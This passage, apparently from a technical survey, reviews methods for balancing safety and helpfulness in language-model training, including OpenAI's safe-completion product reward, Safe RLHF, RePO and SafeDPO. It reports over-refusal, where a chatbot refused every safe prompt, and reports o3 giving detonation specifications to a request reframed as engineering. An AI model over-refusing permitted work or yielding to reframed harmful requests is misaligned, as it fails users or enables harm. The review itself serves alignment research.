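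Agents can lose their safety training too. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate successful completions of harmless web-browsing tasks. Llama 3.1 8B's completion rate rose from 2% to 22% on ordinary test tasks, but also from 24% to 62% on harmful ones. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports similar safety losses in models trained on mathematics, sentiment classification and code, and treats these losses as catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old.

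Unlike Plaut, Hahm and colleagues used imitation instead of DPO. They also measured whether an agent would obey a malicious user, while ToolEmu measures whether it will be careful with a well-meaning one. An agent might still ask for a missing dose after it has stopped refusing to spread misinformation. The 84% figure is therefore not enough to conclude that developers who train for safety first can ignore it afterwards.

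The source of the training examples may also matter. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, found that a model's existing caution gives it some protection when it learns from its own responses, and that training on responses from elsewhere bypasses this protection. In Plaut's experiments, safety persisted even though most of the trajectories came from models other than the one being trained.

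### A trade-off along a line

Plaut plotted each trained model's change in safety against its change in helpfulness. Models that gained more safety generally lost more helpfulness, and a straight line accounted for 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). Repeating the experiments with LoRA adapters of rank 64, which have four times as many trainable parameters, gave almost the same R², 0.75.

Training on the average of the two scores put models on the same trade-off line. At a β of 0.05, it raised average safety by 0.78 and lowered helpfulness by 0.55, close to the result of training on helpfulness and then safety. Some of the trajectories scored well on both, so the tasks themselves don't require this trade-off. By Qwen's scores, GPT-5.1 averaged 2.51 for safety and 2.60 for helpfulness, ahead of all four source models on safety and of all but Phi 4 on helpfulness.

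The trade-off between safety and helpfulness also depended heavily on which model graded the agents. When Qwen graded them, average-score training raised safety by 0.92 and lowered helpfulness by 0.90. When GPT-5 mini graded them, it raised safety by 0.65 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.19. The training pairs also differed, because in each case the evaluator that wasn't grading had selected them. By GPT-5 mini's scores, one version of Phi 4, trained on helpfulness and then safety, improved on both, from 2.20 to 2.30 for helpfulness and from 1.30 to 2.02 for safety. At the other extreme, by Qwen's scores, Llama's helpfulness was 0.84 after average-score training, lower than the 0.99 it had after training on safety alone.

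Bonagiri and colleagues, with Plaut as a co-author, had earlier improved safety on the same 144 tasks without any training and with a much smaller loss of helpfulness. They told 12 models that a model must quit a task if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information to act safely. Average safety rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of its tasks, and its safety score more than doubled while its helpfulness barely changed.

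The scoring may be part of the explanation. Bonagiri and colleagues used a helpfulness prompt that gives credit for explaining why a task can't be finished and for asking the user when necessary, whereas Plaut's counts only accomplishing the task. Their agents' helpfulness scores also had less room to fall. Llama 3.1 8B started at 0.78 in their study and 2.25 in Plaut's, with a version of Qwen 3 32B as evaluator in both cases. The model's safety scores also differed between the studies, even though the safety prompt was the same, so the helpfulness prompt can't be the only reason.

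Other training methods may also avoid the trade-off between safety and helpfulness. *RUBAS* (2026) trains agents by reinforcement learning, with separate scores for tool choice, tool inputs, the final response and helpfulness. It reports better safety across several benchmarks with no loss of usefulness.

### Which responses the average could reject

Plaut leaves open why average-score training failed to produce agents that were both safe and helpful. His rule for selecting pairs may partly explain it, but the explanation below is an inference from his scoring scale, not one of his findings.

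Two trajectories could form a pair only if their average scores were at least 2 points apart. Since averages run from 0 to 3, the rejected trajectory had to average 1 or less and the chosen one 2 or more. A total refusal scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, which averages 1.5, so it could be neither chosen nor rejected.

The same goes for a trajectory that scores 0 for safety and 3 for helpfulness because it completes the task but is likely to cause severe harm. So the pairs included neither of the extremes that training most needed to discourage, refusing everything and completing the task regardless of harm.

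Only responses with one of six (safety, helpfulness) scores could be rejected: (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) and (2, 0). In Plaut's list of behaviours, these scores mostly correspond to unsafe attempts that fail. The guessed Metformin dose scored (1, 3), which averages exactly 2, so it could have been the chosen response if another model had scored (0, 0) on the task.

Plaut's rule admitted only pairs in which one trajectory Pareto-dominated the other, and only those with the largest gaps. An average gap of 2 is a gap of 4 in the total, and no single score can differ by more than 3, so the chosen trajectory had to be better on both safety and helpfulness in every pair. This differs from the usual fault of a weighted score, which is to prefer a refusal to a good answer.

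If he had used dominance alone, the rule would have admitted many more kinds of pair, including those in which the rejected response is a refusal or a reckless completion. Scores are again written as (safety, helpfulness).

| Chosen | Rejected | Gap in average | Average rule | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathers information, acts safely (3, 3) | Refuses (3, 0) | 1.5 | No | Yes |
| Offers clear options (3, 2) | Refuses (3, 0) | 1.0 | No | Yes |
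| Gathers information, acts safely (3, 3) | Completes unsafely (0, 3) | 1.5 | No | Yes |
| Completes with minor risks (2, 3) | Completes unsafely (0, 3) | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Gathers information, acts safely (3, 3) | Fails unsafely (1, 1) | 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Asks for the dose (3, 2) | Guesses the dose (1, 3) | 0.5 | No | No |

Of the possible score combinations for a chosen and a rejected trajectory, 84 satisfy dominance, and only 15 of those meet the 2-point threshold. The number of real pairs would depend on how often models earned each score. Also, a dominance rule can reject a refusal only on tasks where some model found a safe and more helpful response.

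The missing refusals could help explain why training on these pairs reduced helpfulness, even though every chosen trajectory was at least a point more helpful than the rejected one. DPO can lower the probability of a failed unsafe attempt and leave the agent more likely to do something else, such as refuse or ask a question. If no pair rejects a refusal, nothing in the data directly counters that change. Plaut's results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it, because he didn't train on dominance pairs for comparison.

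### How a dominance rule performs elsewhere

Xu and colleagues ran the closest available test. They sampled eight responses to each chat prompt, added the two from the original dataset, and compared two ways of choosing a DPO pair. The first took the responses with the highest and lowest average scores. The second kept only pairs in which the chosen response was better on every score, then took the pair with the largest gap in average score. Compared with the first method, the second raised the harmless rate from 94.03% to 96.34% and the win rate against the starting model from 70.06% to 77.01%.

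That is encouraging for dominance, but Xu and colleagues' filter removed pairs in which the two scores disagreed. Plaut's threshold had already excluded all of those, so his data would need more pairs. The filter also requires a strict improvement on each score. On ToolEmu's scale, it could therefore never make a refusal the rejected response, because a refusal already has the maximum safety score. To allow that, the rule would have to accept ties.

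A large gap does have advantages, however. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, found that filtering for larger score differences improved training, and they extended the result to DPO. Also, a one-point difference on a four-point scale could easily be an evaluator's mistake. Lowering Plaut's threshold from 2 to 1.5 would be a modest compromise. Every pair would still satisfy dominance, and a (3, 3) trajectory could be chosen over a refusal or a reckless completion. At a threshold of 1, conflicting pairs would appear, such as (3, 2) over (0, 3), which a separate dominance filter could remove.

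Requiring dominance discards more training examples as the number of scores grows. When *STAGE* (2026) applied this filter to 15 scores, with 16 responses to each of 20,000 prompts, fewer than 2,000 training examples remained after the filter and the other sampling constraints. With two scores, the loss should be much smaller.

Neither rule would have used the most instructive pair from the medication task, in which asking for the dose beats guessing it. *MINT* (2026) offers a rule that could use it. The rule ranks each response by the lower of its two scores and discards pairs in which those lower scores are too close. The lower score is 2 for asking and 1 for guessing, so with a required margin of one point, the rule could choose asking. It would also rank a refusal and a reckless completion at the bottom, since the lower score for each is 0.

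### Few pairs, small models

Plaut suggests that a shortage of data may also explain the weak result. The average-score datasets had 2,093 pairs using Qwen's scores and 3,580 using GPT-5 mini's, while the single-score datasets had between 10,151 and 13,380. He made three passes over the smaller datasets instead of one, but acknowledges that this is no substitute for more examples. He attributes the shortage to the small number of models that were both safe and helpful. The 2-point threshold probably contributed, since it excluded many pairs that dominance would allow.

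He also cautions that he studied one algorithm, one benchmark and four source models, none of them near the state of the art. The experiments still took about 400 days on a single graphics processor, which limited how far he could extend them. He has no explanation of what changed inside the models.

Relying on one benchmark matters because an agent may learn caution about particular tools instead of caution in general. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that small models trained to ask for confirmation tied the habit to tool names and lost much of it when they were given new tools. One of its training recipes therefore adds labels to the tool descriptions to show, for example, whether a tool only reads data or can destroy it.

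## Multiplying safety by helpfulness: OpenAI's safe-completion training

In 2024, OpenAI described a way of training its chatbots that adds scores for safety rules to a score for helpfulness. For GPT-5, it instead multiplied a safety score by a helpfulness score, so a response that gets zero on either gets a total score of zero.

### Rule-based rewards

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wanted to replace most human safety ratings with written rules. Human ratings had caused them trouble. For example, when ranking replies to users who mentioned self-harm, some raters preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't help users elsewhere.

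A more serious problem appeared when the researchers trained a reward model (a verifier whose score serves as the reward) on human comparisons. The chatbot they trained with it refused every safe prompt in their evaluation. Only a third of the data for safe prompts included a refusal as a bad example, so the reward model's training data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. Safety comparisons caused this problem even though they were only 1% of the data. The researchers fixed it by including a refusal among the poorer responses to every safe prompt. Their experience makes it more plausible that Plaut's agents lost helpfulness because none of his average-score pairs could have a refusal as the rejected response.

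Rule-based rewards start from a policy that assigns each prompt one of three response types. A hard refusal is a short apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, used for self-harm, declines with more sympathy and encourages the user to seek help. For all other prompts, the model should comply. A language model then judges a list of simple statements about each response, such as whether it apologises, criticises the user or contains disallowed content. The total reward is

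total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

where each φ is the probability that a statement, or a combination of statements, is true of the response, and each w is its weight. There are between 18 and 23 of these terms, depending on the response type.

Mu and colleagues didn't choose the weights by hand. They had a model write four responses to each prompt, with a known order of merit. For a prompt that called for a hard refusal, these were a perfect refusal, two flawed ones (preachy, for example) and a response with the disallowed content. They then looked for weights that put the responses in the right order, by minimising this loss over all pairs:

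loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of worse response − total reward of better response)

The loss for a pair is zero when the better response scores at least one point higher than the worse one. Suppose the helpfulness reward is 0.5 for a perfect refusal and 2.0 for burglary instructions. Without any rules, the loss is 1 + 2.0 − 0.5 = 2.5. If the weighted rules add 1 to the refusal's score and subtract 2 from the instructions' score, the totals become 1.5 and 0, and the loss is zero.

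Because there are so few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts for each response type are enough. Mu and colleagues also tried setting weights by hand, from 1 for an ideal response down to −1 for disallowed content. These weights could make the model safer but generally led to more over-refusal.

Members of the research team then compared responses from three versions of a large model without knowing which version had written each one. Of the prompts, 283 called for compliance and 70 for a hard refusal.

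| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Safe prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The version trained on human safety ratings (with the corrected data) never produced unsafe content, but it refused harmless requests, such as explaining how to steal a base in baseball. The version trained with the rules was somewhat less safe but avoided most of this over-refusal.

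The fitted weights didn't remove the trade-off between safety and over-refusal, however. The main experiments used equal numbers of hard-refusal and compliance prompts. When Mu and colleagues changed that ratio, they found a clear trade-off, much as Kim and colleagues later did with their mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Fitting the weights determines which response should rank highest on each prompt, but the developer still decides how many of the training prompts call for refusal.

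The accuracy of the combined reward also depended on the size of the judging model. With the smallest judge, the reward ranked a flawed response above the ideal one in about 33% of comparisons for compliance prompts, but only 5% for hard refusals. With the largest judge, both figures were below 2%. Chatbots trained with larger judges over-refused less, presumably because a refusal is easier for a weak judge to detect than a good answer.

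### Judging the response instead of the request

Under these rules, someone or something still has to decide from the prompt whether the model should refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how this goes wrong with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model trained to refuse harmful requests. A user asks for the electrical specifications needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, phrasing the request as an engineering problem, and o3 supplies them in full. When the user asks for the same information more bluntly, o3 declines in one sentence. The information is equally dangerous in both cases, and the first user might be a fireworks technician or a bomb-maker.

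Yuan and colleagues therefore based the test on the response instead of the request. OpenAI's earlier policy on illicit behaviour required the model to refuse if a prompt sought advice on wrongdoing or came too close to it. The new policy rules out responses that would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". It allows a broad overview of how car thieves work but not targeted, step-by-step help. The shopkeeper's question about shoplifting would probably get similar treatment. Intent still matters, because a user who announces a plan to blow up a building should get a polite refusal even if the information requested is general enough to be allowed.

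Training begins with imitation. A reasoning model receives a prompt together with the written policy for that kind of harm, reasons about how the policy applies, and answers. A second model discards unsafe answers. The remaining reasoning and answers become training targets for the original prompt without the policy attached, so the trained model learns to recall the policy for itself. OpenAI had already used this procedure, called deliberative alignment, for o1 and o3, but there the choice was between complying and refusing. Yuan and colleagues gave the model three options:

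- **Direct answer:** answer fully when the request is harmless.
- **Safe-completion:** give general guidance without operational detail when the content is restricted but not forbidden.
- **Refusal with redirection:** when the model can't safely meet even part of the request, decline politely, explain briefly and offer alternatives.

In one of OpenAI's training examples, a user asks whether they could pay for some gum and walk out with a pair of earbuds hidden in a bag. The target response declines to advise on theft, mentions the legal consequences and suggests saving up for the earbuds.

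### The product rule

Reinforcement learning follows. Two reward models score the final response, one for safety (s) and one for helpfulness (h), both from 0 to 1. A response that fully complies with the policy gets s = 1, a severe or definite violation gets s = 0, and borderline or minor violations fall in between. The reward is

r = h × s

A response can earn a high helpfulness score, h, through either direct or indirect helpfulness. Direct helpfulness is how well the response does what the user asked. Indirect helpfulness is how well it otherwise serves the user's wellbeing and underlying goals, by clearly explaining a refusal or offering useful alternatives.

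Applied to the shopkeeper's candidate pool, the product gives these rewards:

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Careful partial answer | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Full unsafe answer | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The careful partial answer scores highest by a comfortable margin. Multiplying the scores also ranks the compromise at (0.45, 0.45) above both the refusal at (1, 0) and the unsafe answer at (0, 1), which no weighted sum can do. A model that chooses between the refusal and the unsafe answer at random earns nothing, because each response is rewarded separately and both score zero.

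The product behaves differently because the logarithm of r is log h + log s, so it ranks responses by an equally weighted sum of the logarithms of the two scores. With the other score fixed, a fall in one score from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the reward by about 11%, but a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 halves it. If the safety score is zero, the reward is zero however helpful the response is.

This creates a difficulty with requests that the model should refuse. If someone asks for bomb-making instructions, a bare refusal earns 1 × 0 = 0 and a complete set of instructions earns 0 × 1 = 0, so the reward alone gives the model no reason to prefer the refusal. Indirect helpfulness breaks the tie. If a refusal with a reason and some safe alternatives has h = 0.6, it earns 0.6, while the instructions still earn 0. But if the reward model gave that refusal only h = 0.1, a borderline violation with s = 0.2 and h =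 1 would earn twice as much.

Scoring indirect help too highly causes the opposite problem. In the table, the shopkeeper's refusal with alternatives scores only 0.3 for helpfulness. If the reward model gave it 0.7 instead because of the advice about cameras, its reward would be 0.70, higher than that of the careful partial answer. The helpfulness reward model therefore has to determine how much a good alternative is worth compared with an answer, because multiplying the two scores doesn't settle that.

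### A soft limit on harm

Yuan and colleagues describe their aim as maximising helpfulness within safety constraints, but multiplying the safety score s by the helpfulness score h doesn't impose a hard constraint. Doubling helpfulness offsets halving safety, so a response with s = 0.5 and h = 1 earns 0.5, the same as one with s = 1 and h = 0.5.

Smaller trades are probably more common. Suppose a fully safe answer has h = 0.8, and adding some detail would raise h to 0.95 but lower s to 0.9. The reward rises from 0.80 to 0.855, so training favours the extra detail. Requiring s to be at least 0.95 would exclude the more detailed answer, and the methods in the next section impose stricter safety conditions of this kind.

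Because definite violations get s = 0, helpfulness can only compensate for violations that the reward model rates as borderline or minor. This safeguard depends heavily on the reward model's accuracy. If it mistakenly gives a dangerous answer s = 0.6, a fully helpful version of that answer will earn more reward than every fully safe response with h below 0.6. Yuan and colleagues used the plain product, but a developer could make the safeguard stricter by squaring the safety score. With r = h × s², the response with s = 0.5 and h = 1 would earn 0.25, less than the 0.5 earned by the fully safe one.

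### Two comparisons with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training in two ways. First, they ran a controlled comparison of two models similar to o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model. Both had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other training data, but they trained one to refuse and the other to use safe-completion. They also compared two production models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking (the reasoning version of GPT-5). Those models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so the controlled comparison is better evidence about the training method.

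The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Two thirds concerned illicit activity, and the rest concerned hate, erotic content or sensitive information. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model labelled each response safe or unsafe, and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. It also classified each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious, and tended to call arguable cases malicious.

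In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made the model safer on dual-use prompts and left safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts, and by more than one point on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 on all three types of prompt, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Its safe responses were more helpful than o3's.

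On malicious prompts about illicit activity, however, the controlled model trained on safe-completion was slightly less safe than the one trained to refuse. The researchers think the extra failures were probably minor. A small loss isn't surprising, because a model that tries to give a useful reply to a malicious request has more chances to say too much than one that stops after an apology. Still, refusal training kept an advantage on the requests for which refusing is most clearly right.

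The large rise in helpfulness on malicious prompts also needs careful interpretation, because a refusal can score higher without giving the user any of the requested information. On the 1-to-4 scale, a bare refusal gets 1, a response that only offers safety education gets 2, and one that offers concrete alternatives can get 3. The reward for indirect helpfulness encourages this added advice, which may well be worth having. But the small gains on benign and dual-use prompts are better evidence of whether people with legitimate questions got better answers.

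Averaging helpfulness over only the safe responses can also distort the comparison. Suppose a refusal-trained model responds to ten prompts with four good answers rated 4, four bare refusals rated 1 and two unsafe answers. Leaving out the unsafe answers, its average is 20 / 8 = 2.5. A second model gives the same eight safe responses but replaces the two unsafe answers with safe partial ones rated 3, so its average is 26 / 10 = 2.6. The second model scores higher on helpfulness, although no user got more help from it and two got less. It is still the better model because it is safer, but its helpfulness score is higher only because the average now includes the responses to those two prompts.

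### How bad the failures were

In both pairs, the unsafe responses from the model trained on safe-completion were also less harmful than the other model's. A reasoning model that did not see OpenAI's policy rated the harmfulness of each unsafe response as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on how bad the harm would be and how likely it was.

The researchers looked more closely at biology, where a request for ordinary scientific information can be hard to distinguish from a step towards building a weapon. They used 620 prompts, including some harmless questions that looked dangerous. In the controlled pair, the two models were about equally safe, but safe-completion training raised helpfulness by roughly half a point. In the production pair, GPT-5 Thinking was both safer and more helpful than o3. Of its unsafe responses, 14.7% were moderately or highly harmful (11.0% and 3.7%, respectively),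 compared with 42.7% for o3.

Those percentages cover only unsafe responses, but GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer of those than o3 did, so more minor mistakes can't explain the drop. Because the serious share was about a third as large, GPT-5 Thinking's rate of serious failures on these prompts must have been at most about a third of o3's. It is unclear how much of this is due to safe-completion and how much to other differences between the models.

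### What human reviewers thought

Yuan and colleagues also recruited outside reviewers to compare responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers saw each pair of responses, in random order and without the models' names. They rated each response for safety from 0 to 3, with 2 or 3 counting as safe, using their own judgment instead of OpenAI's policy. They also chose the more helpful response.

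| Measure | Controlled: refusal | Controlled: safe-completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responses rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Average safety rating (0–3) | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |
| Share of helpfulness comparisons won | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

Excluding ties, the controlled model trained on safe-completion won about 64% of the helpfulness comparisons. Its safety advantage was small but statistically significant, and it gave a third fewer responses that reviewers considered clearly unsafe. Reviewers also favoured the safe-completion models when choosing the response that better balanced helpfulness and safety.

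These ratings are the strongest evidence that safe-completion made the models more helpful. Reviewers compared the two responses to each prompt even when one or both were unsafe, which avoids the averaging problem. The reviewers also had no stake in OpenAI's definition of a violation.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of the product rule, however. The controlled model differed from the comparison model in both stages of safety training, with three response modes in the first and a new reward in the second. That reward both multiplied the scores and gave credit for indirect help. Yuan and colleagues didn't test an average of the same two scores with the same credit for good refusals, which might have done nearly as well.

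### Safe completions in 2026

OpenAI still uses the term "safe completion", but now mainly for a measurement. The main measure in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, is the "safe completion rate", the share of responses and actions that don't violate OpenAI's policies. The October reports on other models in the family, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also have sections called "Safe Completions". The Astra report's section covers test results and gives no reward formula, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI still multiplies h by s in training.

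A bare refusal passes the safe completion test, even though it would receive no reward under the product rule. OpenAI therefore measures unnecessary refusals separately and plots the two results against each other. Astra does better than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on both. The refusal measure also helps in interpreting other scores, such as resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). OpenAI cautions that GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family, may resist jailbreaks partly because it tends to refuse requests in general, including legitimate ones.

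Biology shows a less complete improvement. These are the scores for the models themselves, without the separate monitoring systems that OpenAI runs alongside them:

| Measure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to severe requests | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Safe responses to dual-use requests | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| Benign requests not over-refused | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 |

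Astra scores better than GPT-5.5 on every row. It is also much safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it refuses 2.2% of benign requests, compared with Sol's 1.1%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found the same pattern when it tested Astra with safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99%. This seems a reasonable tradeoff for a model that might help someone make a pathogen.

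OpenAI has also made the boundary depend on the user. It trained Astra with a more cautious setting that it can turn on for accounts it considers high-risk, and in cybersecurity this setting rules out most dual-use help. Vetted security professionals can get more help than the public. In tests of writing proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a software flaw is real, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks under standard access and 92% under a trusted-access programme called Daybreak Blue. The same working exploit can be a violation for one user and a good answer for another, so a safety score based only on the prompt and the response would leave out the user's status, which OpenAI now takes into account.

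## Putting safety first: Safe RLHF, SafeDPO and Self-Priority Alignment

When a reward multiplies safety by helpfulness, a response can still make up for a small loss of safety by being more helpful. A stricter rule is to choose the most helpful response among those that are safe enough, so a response that falls short on safety is ruled out, however helpful it is.

"Safe enough" implies a threshold above which only helpfulness counts. A safety-first ordering instead picks the safest response and uses helpfulness only to break ties. In the shopkeeper's candidate pool, a safety threshold of 0.7 selects the careful partial answer. A safety-first ordering selects the refusal with alternatives because it has a perfect safety score, and would do so even if the careful answer scored 0.99 for safety.

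Safe RLHF requires a model's responses to be safe on average, while SafeDPO requires every response to be safe. Self-Priority Alignment defines its goal with a threshold but builds its training pairs with a safety-first ordering.

### Separate models for reward and cost

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) adapted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to score helpfulness and harm separately throughout. Crowdworkers first labelled each response safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, theft and self-harm, and harmful otherwise. They then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A detailed answer to "How to become a serial killer" would rank high for helpfulness but low for harmlessness. Crowdworkers agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7%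 when they gave a single overall preference.

The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings trained a cost model, which gives more harmful responses higher scores. The cost model also learned from the safe and harmful labels, so that zero marks the boundary. For a pair in which response A is more harmful than response B, its loss is

loss = −log σ(cost of A − cost of B) − log σ(±cost of A) − log σ(±cost of B)

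with a plus sign for a response labelled harmful and a minus sign for one labelled safe. If a harmful response gets a cost of 2, its label adds about 0.13 to the loss. If it gets −2, on the wrong side of zero, its label adds about 2.13. A model trained only on rankings could tell which of two responses was worse but not whether either was acceptable, so it couldn't support a limit.

### The limit and the multiplier

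Dai and colleagues began with the strict version of the rule, in which every response to every prompt must have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for all possible responses, so they replaced it with a limit on the average:

maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ limit

The limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the second and third. To enforce it, they used a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which sets a price on harm. Training maximises

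average reward − λ × (average cost − limit)

and adjusts λ as it goes:

new λ = λ × exp(α × λ × (average cost − limit))

where α controls how fast the multiplier moves. Suppose λ is 1, α is 0.04 (its value in the later rounds) and the limit is −3. If the average cost is −1, the model is over the limit by 2, and λ rises to about 1.08. If the average cost is −5, λ falls to about 0.92. Harm becomes more expensive while the model breaks the limit and cheaper once it has room to spare.

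At any moment this is still a weighted score. Training divides the expression by 1 + λ, so the weight on safety is λ / (1 + λ), or 0.5 when λ is 1 and 0.8 when λ is 4. The developer chooses the limit, and training searches for a weight that meets it.

Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF's moving weight on cost with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 or more, and of 0.5 or less, improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF when judged by GPT-4. The comparison favours a moving weight, although a fixed weight between 2 and 5 might have come closer to Safe RLHF.

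The Safe RLHF researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a small model. Over three rounds of training, the share of responses to test prompts that crowdworkers flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators also found the final model more helpful than the original, by 364 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons. The multiplier wasn't the only cause of these improvements, because each round also added new human comparisons, and from the second round the researchers added prompts written to provoke harmful responses from the latest model.

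*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same multiplier to models that handle images as well as text, while *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead.

### How refusals pay for unsafe answers

A limit on average cost lets very safe responses offset unsafe ones, which Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model gives one response with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though the second response is unsafe.

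Suppose that a model responds to ten prompts and that, as before, each refusal has a cost of −10 and each unsafe answer has a cost of 5.

| Unsafe answers | Refusals | Average cost | Meets a limit of 0 | Meets a limit of −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | −7.0 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 6 | −4.0 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 4 | −1.0 | Yes | No |
| 7 | 3 | +0.5 | No | No |

A model that gave ten careful partial answers, each safe with a cost of −1, would also average −1 and break the stricter limit, while a model that gave four unsafe answers and six refusals would meet it. Lowering the limit therefore reduces unsafe answers only by requiring more very safe responses to offset them, and refusals are the easiest very safe responses to produce.

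The multiplier λ adds to the pressure to refuse. With λ at 1, a refusal with a cost score of −10 gains 9 points over a careful answer with a score of −1, although both are safe. A limit on average cost can therefore produce too many refusals on some prompts and too much harm on others.

Peng and colleagues closed the loophole by counting only violations. Their method, RePO, replaces each cost with

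max(cost, 0)

so the refusal counts as 0, the unsafe answer still counts as 5, and the average of 2.5 is over the limit. When a response is safe, training considers only its reward, and the careful answer no longer loses points to the refusal for being less emphatically safe. The penalty on unsafe responses can rise during training, up to a cap, but never falls.

To test the idea, they took a model whose average cost already met the limit although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit didn't make it safer, whereas RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses. They also compared the two methods on two starting models:

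| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe by the cost model | Safe by GPT-4 | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Imitation only | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
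| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost almost 7 points below zero, yet the same cost model classified 23% of its responses as unsafe. The low costs of the safe responses offset the high costs of the unsafe ones in the average. RePO did better on every measure in the table.

The cost model's figures probably overstate how safe the responses are, since it also supplied the training signal. GPT-4 rated far fewer responses safe on a mostly different set of prompts, but RePO still came out well ahead. RePO penalizes unsafe responses but doesn't guarantee safety, and the cost model still scored between 4% and 9% of its responses as unsafe. The main results don't include a test of over-refusal, so they don't show whether removing the bonus for emphatic refusals made them less common.

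*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors from other researchers that tighten the average limit. One requires high statistical confidence that the model is safe, and the other constrains the whole distribution of costs.

### SafeDPO: reordering the pairs

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, returned to the strict rule that Dai and colleagues had stated and then relaxed. They treat an unsafe response as having a reward of minus infinity. The ideal model then gives each safe response a probability proportional to

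p₀ × e^(reward / β)

where p₀ is the frozen copy's probability and β sets how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. Every unsafe response gets a probability of zero.

Suppose the frozen copy gives a refusal a probability of 0.2, a careful answer 0.3 and an unsafe answer 0.5, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and a β of 1. The ideal probabilities are about 4%, 17% and 78% without the safety rule, and about 20%, 80% and zero with it. The careful answer is about four times as likely as the refusal in both cases. In theory, then, ruling out unsafe responses doesn't favour refusals over other safe responses.

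Kim and colleagues showed that ordinary DPO can aim for this ideal without a reward model or a cost model. It needs pairs of responses that say which is more helpful, plus a safe or unsafe label for each response. The labels determine what happens to the pair:

| More helpful response | Less helpful response | What training does |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Prefers the more helpful response |
| Safe | Unsafe | Prefers the more helpful response |
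| Unsafe | Safe | Swaps the pair and prefers the less helpful response |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Discards the pair |

For the shopkeeper's question, the careful partial answer would be the chosen response over either refusal if it were labeled safe. The full unsafe answer would lose to all three of the others. This is a threshold rule because it depends only on whether a response is labeled safe or unsafe, not on how safe it is.

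SafeDPO also has an optional safety margin, Δ. When a pair sets a safe response against an unsafe one, the loss becomes

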